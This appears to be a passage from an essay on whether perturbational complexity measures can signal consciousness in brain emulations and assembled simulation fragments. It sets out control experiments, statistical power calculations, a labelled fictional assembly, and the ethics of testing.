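A natural response is to extend the test in small steps, from people who can report their experiences to people who can't, and from people to other mammals. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* extended it to rats, computing PCI-ST with the settings used for people and stimulating an area similar to one that clinicians often stimulate. The paper describes this as the first direct use of a PCI measure in a living non-human animal. As with the mice, most people accept this step because the brains are so similar to ours.

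The next step could be an emulation of a rat whose PCI-ST the team already knows. If the emulation's score rose and fell with the rat's, the team would know that it had captured how the rat's brain responds. But small steps help only if people agree on which differences are small, and they would disagree about this one. Replacing a rat with a perfect emulation of it is the smallest step in the series for somebody who thinks that only organisation matters, but the largest for somebody who thinks that living tissue matters, however well the scores match.

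That agreement is a long way off. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) say that one of the most important developments would be a test for consciousness that works for patients, animals, organoids and AI, which the field doesn't have. They cite one review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found that only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory.

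### A ring of cells with a high score

The index can go badly wrong outside the brain. A simple example is a ring of 400 cells, each set to 0 or 1, that follows Rule 30, a well-known simple rule with irregular results. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. If every cell is 0, nothing changes. If we flip one cell to 1, a pattern spreads in both directions until it fills the ring.

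The first 32 values of the flipped cell are 11011100110001011001001110101110. Lempel-Ziv parsing cuts them into nine pieces:

1 · 10 · 111 · 00 · 11000 · 10110 · 0100 · 11101 · 01110

That is one more piece than the irregular response has in the table of hand-worked examples, and three times as many as the on-then-off response has. Over 750 steps, the whole ring gives a matrix of 300,000 entries, about the size of a clinical one. By a rough estimate, its PCI would be 0.8, higher than that of any waking volunteer in the calibration. The pattern is very simple in another sense, because anyone who knows the rule can regenerate the matrix from one line of code. Its PCI would still be high because Lempel-Ziv parsing only detects repeats, and the pattern has few of them.

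Clinicians average over many pulses, which partly protects the clinical procedure against such cases. If each trial starts from a new row of cells set by coin tosses, flipping one cell gives a row that is just as random. With enough trials, the average response to the flip is therefore zero, and the team would report "no response". This is another reason to vary the starting state between trials.

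However, if the ring returns to all zeros before each pulse, every trial gives the same pattern and averaging preserves it. Some noise in the recording would give the bootstrap a baseline without affecting the cells. The ring then passes every step of the procedure with a score of about 0.8, yet hardly anybody thinks it has experiences. A score above 0.31 therefore can't by itself be a sign of experience in an arbitrary system. This doesn't refute the hypothesis behind PCI, which doesn't include the claim that integration and differentiation are sufficient for consciousness.

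The same difficulty arises with less artificial networks. Du and Huang suggest that a strong response to small perturbations may be a necessary condition for consciousness. They also report, from their earlier theoretical work, that randomly connected networks respond most strongly at the border between ordered and chaotic activity. A network can reach that border without resembling a brain in any other way. If a simulated column is near it, a strong response may reflect a general property of networks more than anything about cortex.

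### Whether an emulation counts as a brain

A defender of PCI can fairly reply that clinicians never offered it as a test for rings of cells. They use it on human brains, which they already know have the mechanisms for consciousness, to find out whether those mechanisms are working. But anyone who gives this reply has to argue that a simulated column is similar enough to a human brain before applying the cutoff to it.

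The simulated brains in the studies above are too coarse to belong there. A faithful emulation would have a much better claim, because it would share the brain's detailed organisation, though not its material or the way its physical parts act directly on one another. After this reply, the disagreement is therefore about which of these similarities matters.

Fragments pose a further problem, even in living tissue. Destexhe and colleagues describe experiments in which responses within one cortical area of waking mice were about as complex as responses across several areas. Hardly anyone thinks each area of a mouse's cortex has its own experiences. A good emulation of one area, with input and feedback that stand in for the rest of the brain, might also respond as richly as a whole waking cortex. The score would then show that the area behaves as it does in a waking animal, but not whether it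 is conscious by itself.

### Three verdicts on a high score

Whether a high score in an emulation is a reason to worry depends on one's theory of consciousness, and the main theories disagree.

Tononi and Koch argue that under integrated information theory the simulated score is irrelevant, because only the computer's physical structure counts. When two neurons are connected in a brain, one acts directly on the other. In an ordinary computer, the voltages of two connected simulated neurons are numbers in memory cells that have no such connection. The processor reads both numbers, computes new values and writes them back, using the same circuits it would use to calculate a payroll. A team that accepted the theory would have to perturb the chips instead of the simulated cortex, and might get a different answer for a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron, wired together as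 in a brain.

Functionalists can give the simulated score some weight, but probably less than one might expect. They care about what a system's states do, such as how pain makes an animal protect the injured part and avoid whatever hurt it. The ring of cells has complexity without any of these functions, so a functionalist has no reason to think it conscious. A faithful emulation of a waking mouse brain would have both a high score and the functions, but the functions would be the main reason to think it conscious. If a functionalist already believes that an emulation can be conscious, a high PCI is evidence that it is currently in a waking or dreaming state rather than in deep sleep. Clinicians use the index in roughly this way with patients.

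On a third family of views, consciousness depends on living matter. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If this is right, an emulation with a PCI of 0.6 is no more likely to be conscious than one with a PCI of 0.1. Seth also points out that if people mistakenly attribute consciousness to artificial systems and give them rights, they may be unable to switch them off even when those systems act against human interests. Stopping work because of a meaningless score would also be harmful, though less so.

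A team doesn't have to choose among these views, but its uncertainty limits what a score can show. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, and that otherwise no simulation on an ordinary computer is conscious. Then no PCI, however high, should raise its estimate that the emulation is conscious above 30%, because the score isn't evidence about which theory is true. But a 30% chance would easily justify some care. Veit and Browning recommend a precautionary principle because waiting for certainty could mean causing harm by accident.

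### When a low score reassures

If consciousness requires integration and differentiation, a low score is some evidence that it is absent. That evidence is not conclusive even in people, since a few minimally conscious patients scored below the cutoff. A simulation can score low for many more reasons, including measurement mistakes such as a pulse that is too weak, time steps that are too fine, or a badly chosen pulse site.

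A low score can also result from properties of the fragment that are easy to change, such as strong adaptation or too little inhibition. Destexhe and colleagues argue that too much inhibition can also lower the score by stopping the pulse from spreading. In these cases, a low score is weak evidence of how the fragment will behave after its settings change, just as a low score during deep sleep doesn't mean that a person can't wake up.

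A low score is informative only if the team shows that its procedure could have produced a high one. The team could run the same analysis, with the same number of units, pulses and time steps, on a similarly sized simulation known to respond in a complex way. If that simulation scores high while the fragment scores low from every pulse site and at every plausible level of background input, inhibition and adaptation, the low score probably reflects the fragment's organisation.

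How reassuring this is again depends on the theory. People who tie consciousness to living matter weren't worried about the fragment anyway. Those who accept integrated information theory would still want to know about the hardware. A functionalist has good reason to be reassured if they think experience needs a large, integrated system, but not if they think a very simple system could feel pain, because a small circuit could do whatever pain requires without ever giving a complex response to a pulse.

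## Tracking the measures while a simulation is assembled

A team that can't use a human threshold can still measure its simulation the same way at every assembly stage and check whether joining the latest fragment changed the score. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have published separately. Nobody has validated the combination, and even if it works as intended, it only detects a rise in integration, which doesn't establish that experience has begun.

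### Holding the measurement still

The team first chooses a home fragment, where it will give every pulse and make every recording. It might divide the home fragment's neurons into 100 groups and record them for 300 milliseconds in 5-millisecond steps. That gives a matrix of 6,000 entries, which stays the same size however many fragments the team adds. The score is the Lempel-Ziv count divided by the count for shuffled surrogates. The added fragments affect the score only through the signals they send to the home fragment. The team should later repeat the test with each added fragment as the home fragment, because a new loop between two added fragments might not change the original home fragment's response.

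The simulator's time step also has to stay the same. Linssen and Koene warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025) that too long a step makes simulated neurons fire together artificially, an effect that fades as the step gets shorter. A team whose simulation is slowing down will be tempted to lengthen the step, and should measure the earlier stages again if it does.

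The pulse should stay the same size relative to the background, meaning the ordinary fluctuations in the home fragment's input. New fragments add to those fluctuations, so a pulse of constant absolute size would become relatively weaker at every stage. The team can vary the strength from a tenth of the background to ten times it, the range that Goldman and colleagues used in their whole-brain model. It's also safer to give each pulse in a fresh run than to give a long train of them in one run. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) reports that repeated stimulation depressed the response of living tissue, and a simulation whose neurons adapt could do the same.

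At every stage, the team measures the simulation in a wake-like setting and a slow-wave setting. A scan like the one Sacha and colleagues ran would help to find these settings. They gave a network of 10,000 spiking neurons a 120-millisecond stimulus and timed how long the activity outlasted it. For each combination of adaptation and synaptic decay time, they averaged 20 runs with different noise. At each decay time, the activity died out above a critical level of adaptation. A team can look for the same boundary in its fragment and choose one setting well to each side.

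The team can use these two settings to check whether the measurement works. If the wake-like setting doesn't score clearly higher than the slow-wave one, the team should record "no reading" for that stage rather than a low score. The difference between the two scores also gives the team a scale for judging later changes.

### Cutting the links

A score can rise after a join for reasons that have nothing to do with the fragments affecting each other. Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, define a measure that makes this easy to see. It needs no pulse. The analyst correlates the activity of every pair of units, sorts the correlations into m bins, and checks how evenly they fill the bins:

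functional complexity = 1 − [m / (2(m − 1))] × Σ |p − 1/m|

Here p is the share of pairs in a bin. The measure is 0 if all the correlations fall in one bin, as they do when the units are all independent or all synchronised, and 1 if they are spread evenly across the bins.

Suppose a fragment is completely synchronised, so every correlation is 1 and the functional complexity is 0. The team then adds a second synchronised fragment without connecting it to the first. Pairs within a fragment still have a correlation of 1, but pairs that span the two fragments have a correlation near 0. With 20 bins, the pairs now occupy two bins instead of one, which raises the functional complexity to 1/19, or about 0.05, even though the fragments don't interact.

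Recording only in the home fragment avoids this problem, but new fragments still send input that can stop the home fragment's slow waves. The team therefore runs every stage twice, first with the fragments exchanging signals normally (the intact version) and then with the links removed (the cut version). In the cut version, each fragment receives a recording of the others made without the pulse, as in the control already described for a pair of fragments. If a measure rises only in the intact version, the pulse's effects left the home fragment and came back.

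The team should check that the home fragment fires at about the same rate in both versions, because the recording may not fully replace live input. The team also needs a different test for one-way influence, such as transfer entropy across the join, because signals that leave the home fragment and never return don't change its response.

A further control is to remove the same number of links at random from inside the fragments. Zamora-López and colleagues did something similar with four wiring maps. They removed the links between the best-connected nodes and compared the loss of functional complexity with the losses from 100,000 random cuts of equal size. No random cut reduced complexity more in the worm or the macaque, but 1.5% did in the cat and 22% did in the human, so the human result could easily have come from losing that many links anywhere. They calculated complexity from the maps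 rather than simulating spiking neurons, but the control works the same way.

The links can also be weakened gradually. *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities* (2026) uses a parameter that takes a network from uniform connections to fully separate modules, and sets it separately for excitatory and inhibitory connections. A team could weaken the two kinds separately to see which of them a gap depends on.

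A team could sensibly practise on a network where the answer is known. Zamora-López and colleagues built one with 256 nodes in four modules, averaging 24 connections per node. They moved connections from within modules to between them, keeping the total constant. Functional complexity was highest when each node had 19 connections inside its module and 5 outside it. If a team simulates such a network with no connections between modules, the intact and cut versions are the same network, so any consistent difference in their results is a bug.

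Researchers can also make a physical version of the cut in living tissue. In *Multiple neuron clusters on Micro-Electrode Arrays as an in vitro model*, researchers grew four populations of neurons separated by a cross-shaped mask. They removed the mask on day 5, and by day 18 the populations had connected. Cultures that kept the mask would serve as the cut version. The arrangement of connections also matters in a dish. *Microfluidic cell engineering on high-density microelectrode arrays* compares 14 modular cultures with 14 grown at random, and the modular ones had significantly higher functional complexity.

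### How many runs

Scores vary from run to run, so the team needs enough runs to distinguish a real gap from noise. A run here means one complete score, averaged over its own set of pulses. For a 5% test with 80% power, which would detect a real difference four times in five, the usual formula is

runs in each version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.25, the smallest gap between groups in the patient models of Stikvoort and colleagues, takes about 251 independent runs per version at each stage. An effect of 0.57, the largest gap there, takes about 49.

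Those values of d only illustrate what a small and a medium effect might look like, because the spread behind them includes differences between people. A team should measure the spread in its own simulation and decide on the smallest rise it cares about. Each of the 251 runs also needs its own noise and starting state, so pulsing one run 251 times isn't enough. If the simulation emulates a particular brain, the wiring can stay the same across runs, because the question is about that brain.

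Calculating the scores can take a lot of computing. If each score uses 150 pulses at two-second intervals, 251 scores in each of the two versions take about 42 hours of simulated time for one setting and one pulse strength. A small fragment that runs in real time would take less than two days. At the speed of the human-scale run at Fudan University, the same pulses would take about seven months.

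More stages also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 stages has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Four stages measured at five pulse strengths also make 20 tests, although their results won't be fully independent. The standard correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each stage at 0.25%, which brings the overall chance to about 5%. Detecting an effect of 0.25 then takes about 478 runs per version instead of 251.

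Repeating only the stages that raise an alarm takes fewer runs, because most stages then need only the first batch. With about 336 runs per version, a 5% test has 90% power. If the team stops only when a second, fresh batch also shows the gap, it still catches about 81% of real effects of that size, and false alarms drop to at most one stage in 400.

Comparing each stage only with the one before can miss a slow drift. If every join raises the measure by a tenth of a standard deviation, a comparison with 251 runs per stage detects the rise only about one time in five. After five joins the total rise is half a standard deviation, which a comparison with the first stage would almost certainly detect. The team should make both comparisons. Testing whether the gap between the versions has grown, rather than whether one exists, requires twice as many runs because it compares two differences.

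### Writing the rule first

Before the first run, the team should write down what will count as an alarm and how it will respond, because people who have spent two years building a simulation will find it easy to think of harmless explanations for a high score. The rule should specify the score, the settings, the number of runs and the smallest gap that matters. It should also specify who decides whether work can continue, preferably somebody outside the team, and what happens if there is no reading.

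Researchers who grow brain tissue have discussed something similar. Participants at the Asilomar Conference proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function trigger a mandatory ethical review, where researchers would otherwise only have to report their work. The participants didn't attach numbers to these triggers.

### A fictional assembly

Suppose a team plans to join four fragments, beginning with a column of cortex as the home fragment. Its pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.08, and it decides that a gap of 0.04 would matter. It plans 100 runs per version and commits in writing to stop adding fragments and ask an outside reviewer if the intact version scores more than 0.03 above the cut version, and does so again in a fresh batch. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the first batch at about one stage in 250. If the real gap were 0.04, the first batch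 would show a gap above 0.03 about four times in five.

| Stage | Fragment added | Slow-wave, intact | Wake-like, intact | Wake-like, cut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First column | 0.15 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 2 | Neighbouring column | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Piece of thalamus | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 4 | More distant column | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

At stage two, the intact version's score rises by 0.05, more than four times its standard error. The cut version's score rises by 0.04, so most of the change comes from the extra input. Without the cut version, the team would probably have reported that integration was increasing.

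At stage three, the versions give different results. A second batch gives a gap of 0.12, and the team stops. It may conclude that the effects of a pulse now leave the first column, change what other fragments do, and return reliably enough to make the column's response more varied. The gap is nearly as large as the difference between the slow-wave and wake-like settings in the column alone, so the effect isn't minor. The team can also test where the loop runs by cutting only the links between the thalamus and the second column. If the gap remains, the main loop probably runs directly between the thalamus and the first column.

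The team may not conclude that the simulation has become conscious, or that it wasn't conscious in the first two stages. The values in the table aren't on the human scale, so the 0.49 isn't a pass mark. One reason for thinking the simulation unlikely to have experiences was that its parts hardly affected one another, and that reason is now weaker.

Suppose the reviewer allows one more join, with shorter runs, and the gap shrinks to 0.06. When the team halves the strength of all the links between fragments, the gap grows to 0.17. The full-strength links had pushed the simulation past the peak that simulated whole brains also show at intermediate coupling. The fourth stage is therefore capable of more integration than the third, despite its smaller gap at full strength. The team should apply its rule to the largest gap across the link strengths it tests, after confirming that gap in new runs.

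### How the readings fail

| Failure | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Few significant responses, and many runs without a score | The share of runs without a score, and the background input |
| Saturation | Nearly all groups stay active together, and stronger pulses change nothing | Whether the average correlation is close to 1 |
| Chaos | Single runs look complex, but the average response shrinks as the team adds pulses | Whether two halves of the pulses give the same pattern |
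| Coupling past the peak | The score falls although the links are stronger | Whether weaker links bring the score back up |

Silent runs are easy to recognise individually but can distort an average over many runs. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) describes simulated cultures whose complexity was undefined when they were silent or when their activity was too sparse to form clear peaks. Longer axons, which connect a network better, made undefined values rarer. Suppose only 40 of 100 runs give a score at one stage, averaging 0.40, and all 100 give a score at the next, averaging 0.36. The average has fallen even though the simulation now responds in every run. The team should always report the share of runs without a score.

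The risk from saturation depends on the measure. Zamora-López and colleagues found that neural complexity, which compares parts of a system at the same moment, kept increasing with coupling and was highest when the whole network had synchronised, so a team using it could mistake a seizure for progress. Their own measure, functional complexity, peaked when the average correlation was about 0.5. The average correlation rises steadily with coupling, so recording it alongside the score helps show which side of the peak the simulation is on.

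The check for chaos is a version of the split-half test that Linssen and Koene describe, which compares results from two halves of a test. If chaotic divergence produced most of the pattern, the halves will differ in which groups responded and when.

### Whether the test could do the harm

The procedure requires the team to put its simulation into a wake-like state and disturb it hundreds of times. If the simulation can have experiences, this may cause them.

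The pulse is probably the smaller worry. The weakest pulses in the sweep are no larger than the fluctuations the fragment already receives, so there is little reason to think they would make the difference between experience and none. This argument is less convincing for the strongest pulses, but a team could leave those out if the weaker ones already give a clear reading.

The wake-like setting and the number of runs are harder to defend. Sandberg told Live Science that the ability to run, stop, delete and restore many instances of an emulation confuses many ethical systems, and a test with 251 runs per version does this on a large scale. If the team had planned only ten minutes of wake-like simulation, the 42 hours of testing would increase the exposure about 250 times. If it had planned thousands of hours for ordinary research, testing first would add very little exposure and might prevent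 much more. The objection is therefore strong when a fragment is woken only for the test, but weak when it will soon run awake anyway.

The team can also reduce the exposure by starting with recordings it already has, then testing the slow-wave setting, and going on to the wake-like setting only if neither has raised an alarm. Large effects need few runs to detect. An effect of 1.13, the difference between waking and deep sleep in Stikvoort and colleagues' models, takes about 13 runs per version. The team could therefore check the results after a small first batch and stop if the gap is already obvious, as long as it plans these checks in advance and counts them as extra tests.

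Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, find a similar conflict in AI development. They argue that protecting people from unaligned systems interacts with avoiding mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration, and that doing both would be extremely challenging. A team assembling a simulation faces a conflict within a single aim, because testing whether the simulation could be harmed risks harming it.

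### Whether a poor measure is worse than none

Someone might accept all of this and still prefer that the team had no measure, because a reassuring chart could make the team less careful than it would be if it knew it was ignorant.

This objection holds against a team that replaces ordinary caution with the measure, but not against one that uses both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ordinary caution would stop half of all assemblies that were about to have experiences. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that experience in a simulation goes along with what the measure detects, and that if it does, the measure catches 80% of cases. The measure would then catch 24% of cases overall, so a team that relied on it alone would do much worse than before. A team that used both would stop 62%, if the two worked independently.

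In practice, a team can stop work when the measure raises an alarm, but it shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as permission to do anything its other rules forbid. Those rules might require a review, whatever the score, at a certain number of neurons or before anyone adds a pain pathway or a body. The Asilomar Conference's report says much the same about living tissue, that a lack of evidence for a capacity doesn't guarantee its absence. It notes that honeybees, which researchers increasingly recognise as potentially sentient, have fewer neurons than some complex organoids.

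The drawback of a one-way rule is that people will relax after 15 uneventful stages, whatever the document says. This is probably the best reason to give the decision to someone who didn't build the simulation.

### Other proposals for testing emulations

Most published proposals are for testing something more complete than a fragment. Linssen and Koene propose testing how faithfully a whole-brain emulation reproduces the person it came from. They would first test the network's dynamics, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony and the complexity of the response to a stimulus. They would then give the emulation psychological tests, such as mazes, memory tasks and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They acknowledge that the field has no standard set of tests and that it isn't clear what scores would be adequate.

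Only the network tests make sense for a fragment, but they could still be useful, particularly comparing the model with versions that use a different time step or numerical precision. If a gap disappears in one of those versions, the team has found a software problem rather than a change in integration.

The proposals from the Asilomar Conference concern tissue that is closer to a partly built brain. Besides review triggers, participants suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show evident sentience, and watching for sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. Assembloids already pass signals from one part to the next when researchers stimulate one end, so an experimenter could in principle repeat the cut-link test on them. The participants' list covers more than integration, which is useful because a small circuit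 might matter morally without being highly integrated. But it leaves more to the reviewer's judgment, because most of the items don't yet have a defined calculation.

*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint, goes further and argues that whole-brain emulation lets researchers measure digital suffering. It starts from a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems used an emulated fly brain to drive a simulated body. From three experiments on genetically altered mice, it concludes that how much a brain suffers depends on how it becomes more intelligent, not on how intelligent it is. Such experiments could suggest which changes to an emulated mouse are risky. But their evidence about emotion comes from the behaviour of living mice, so applying it to an emulation still requires assuming that the same organisation produces the same feelings.

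Some philosophers would instead monitor an emulation for the functional signs of suffering known from people, and keep it out of those states. For a team concerned about welfare, this is more informative than any measure of complexity, because a complex response can accompany pleasure, pain or neither. It works best for a complete emulation organised like a human brain, where the signs have a good chance of meaning the same thing. A fragment may lack the systems that pain-related activity affects in a whole brain.

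Passing a fidelity test also shouldn't reassure anyone about an emulation's welfare. Linssen and Koene want an emulation to match its original rather than get the best score, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. By the same standard, a faithful emulation of a mouse in pain has to respond as that mouse does.
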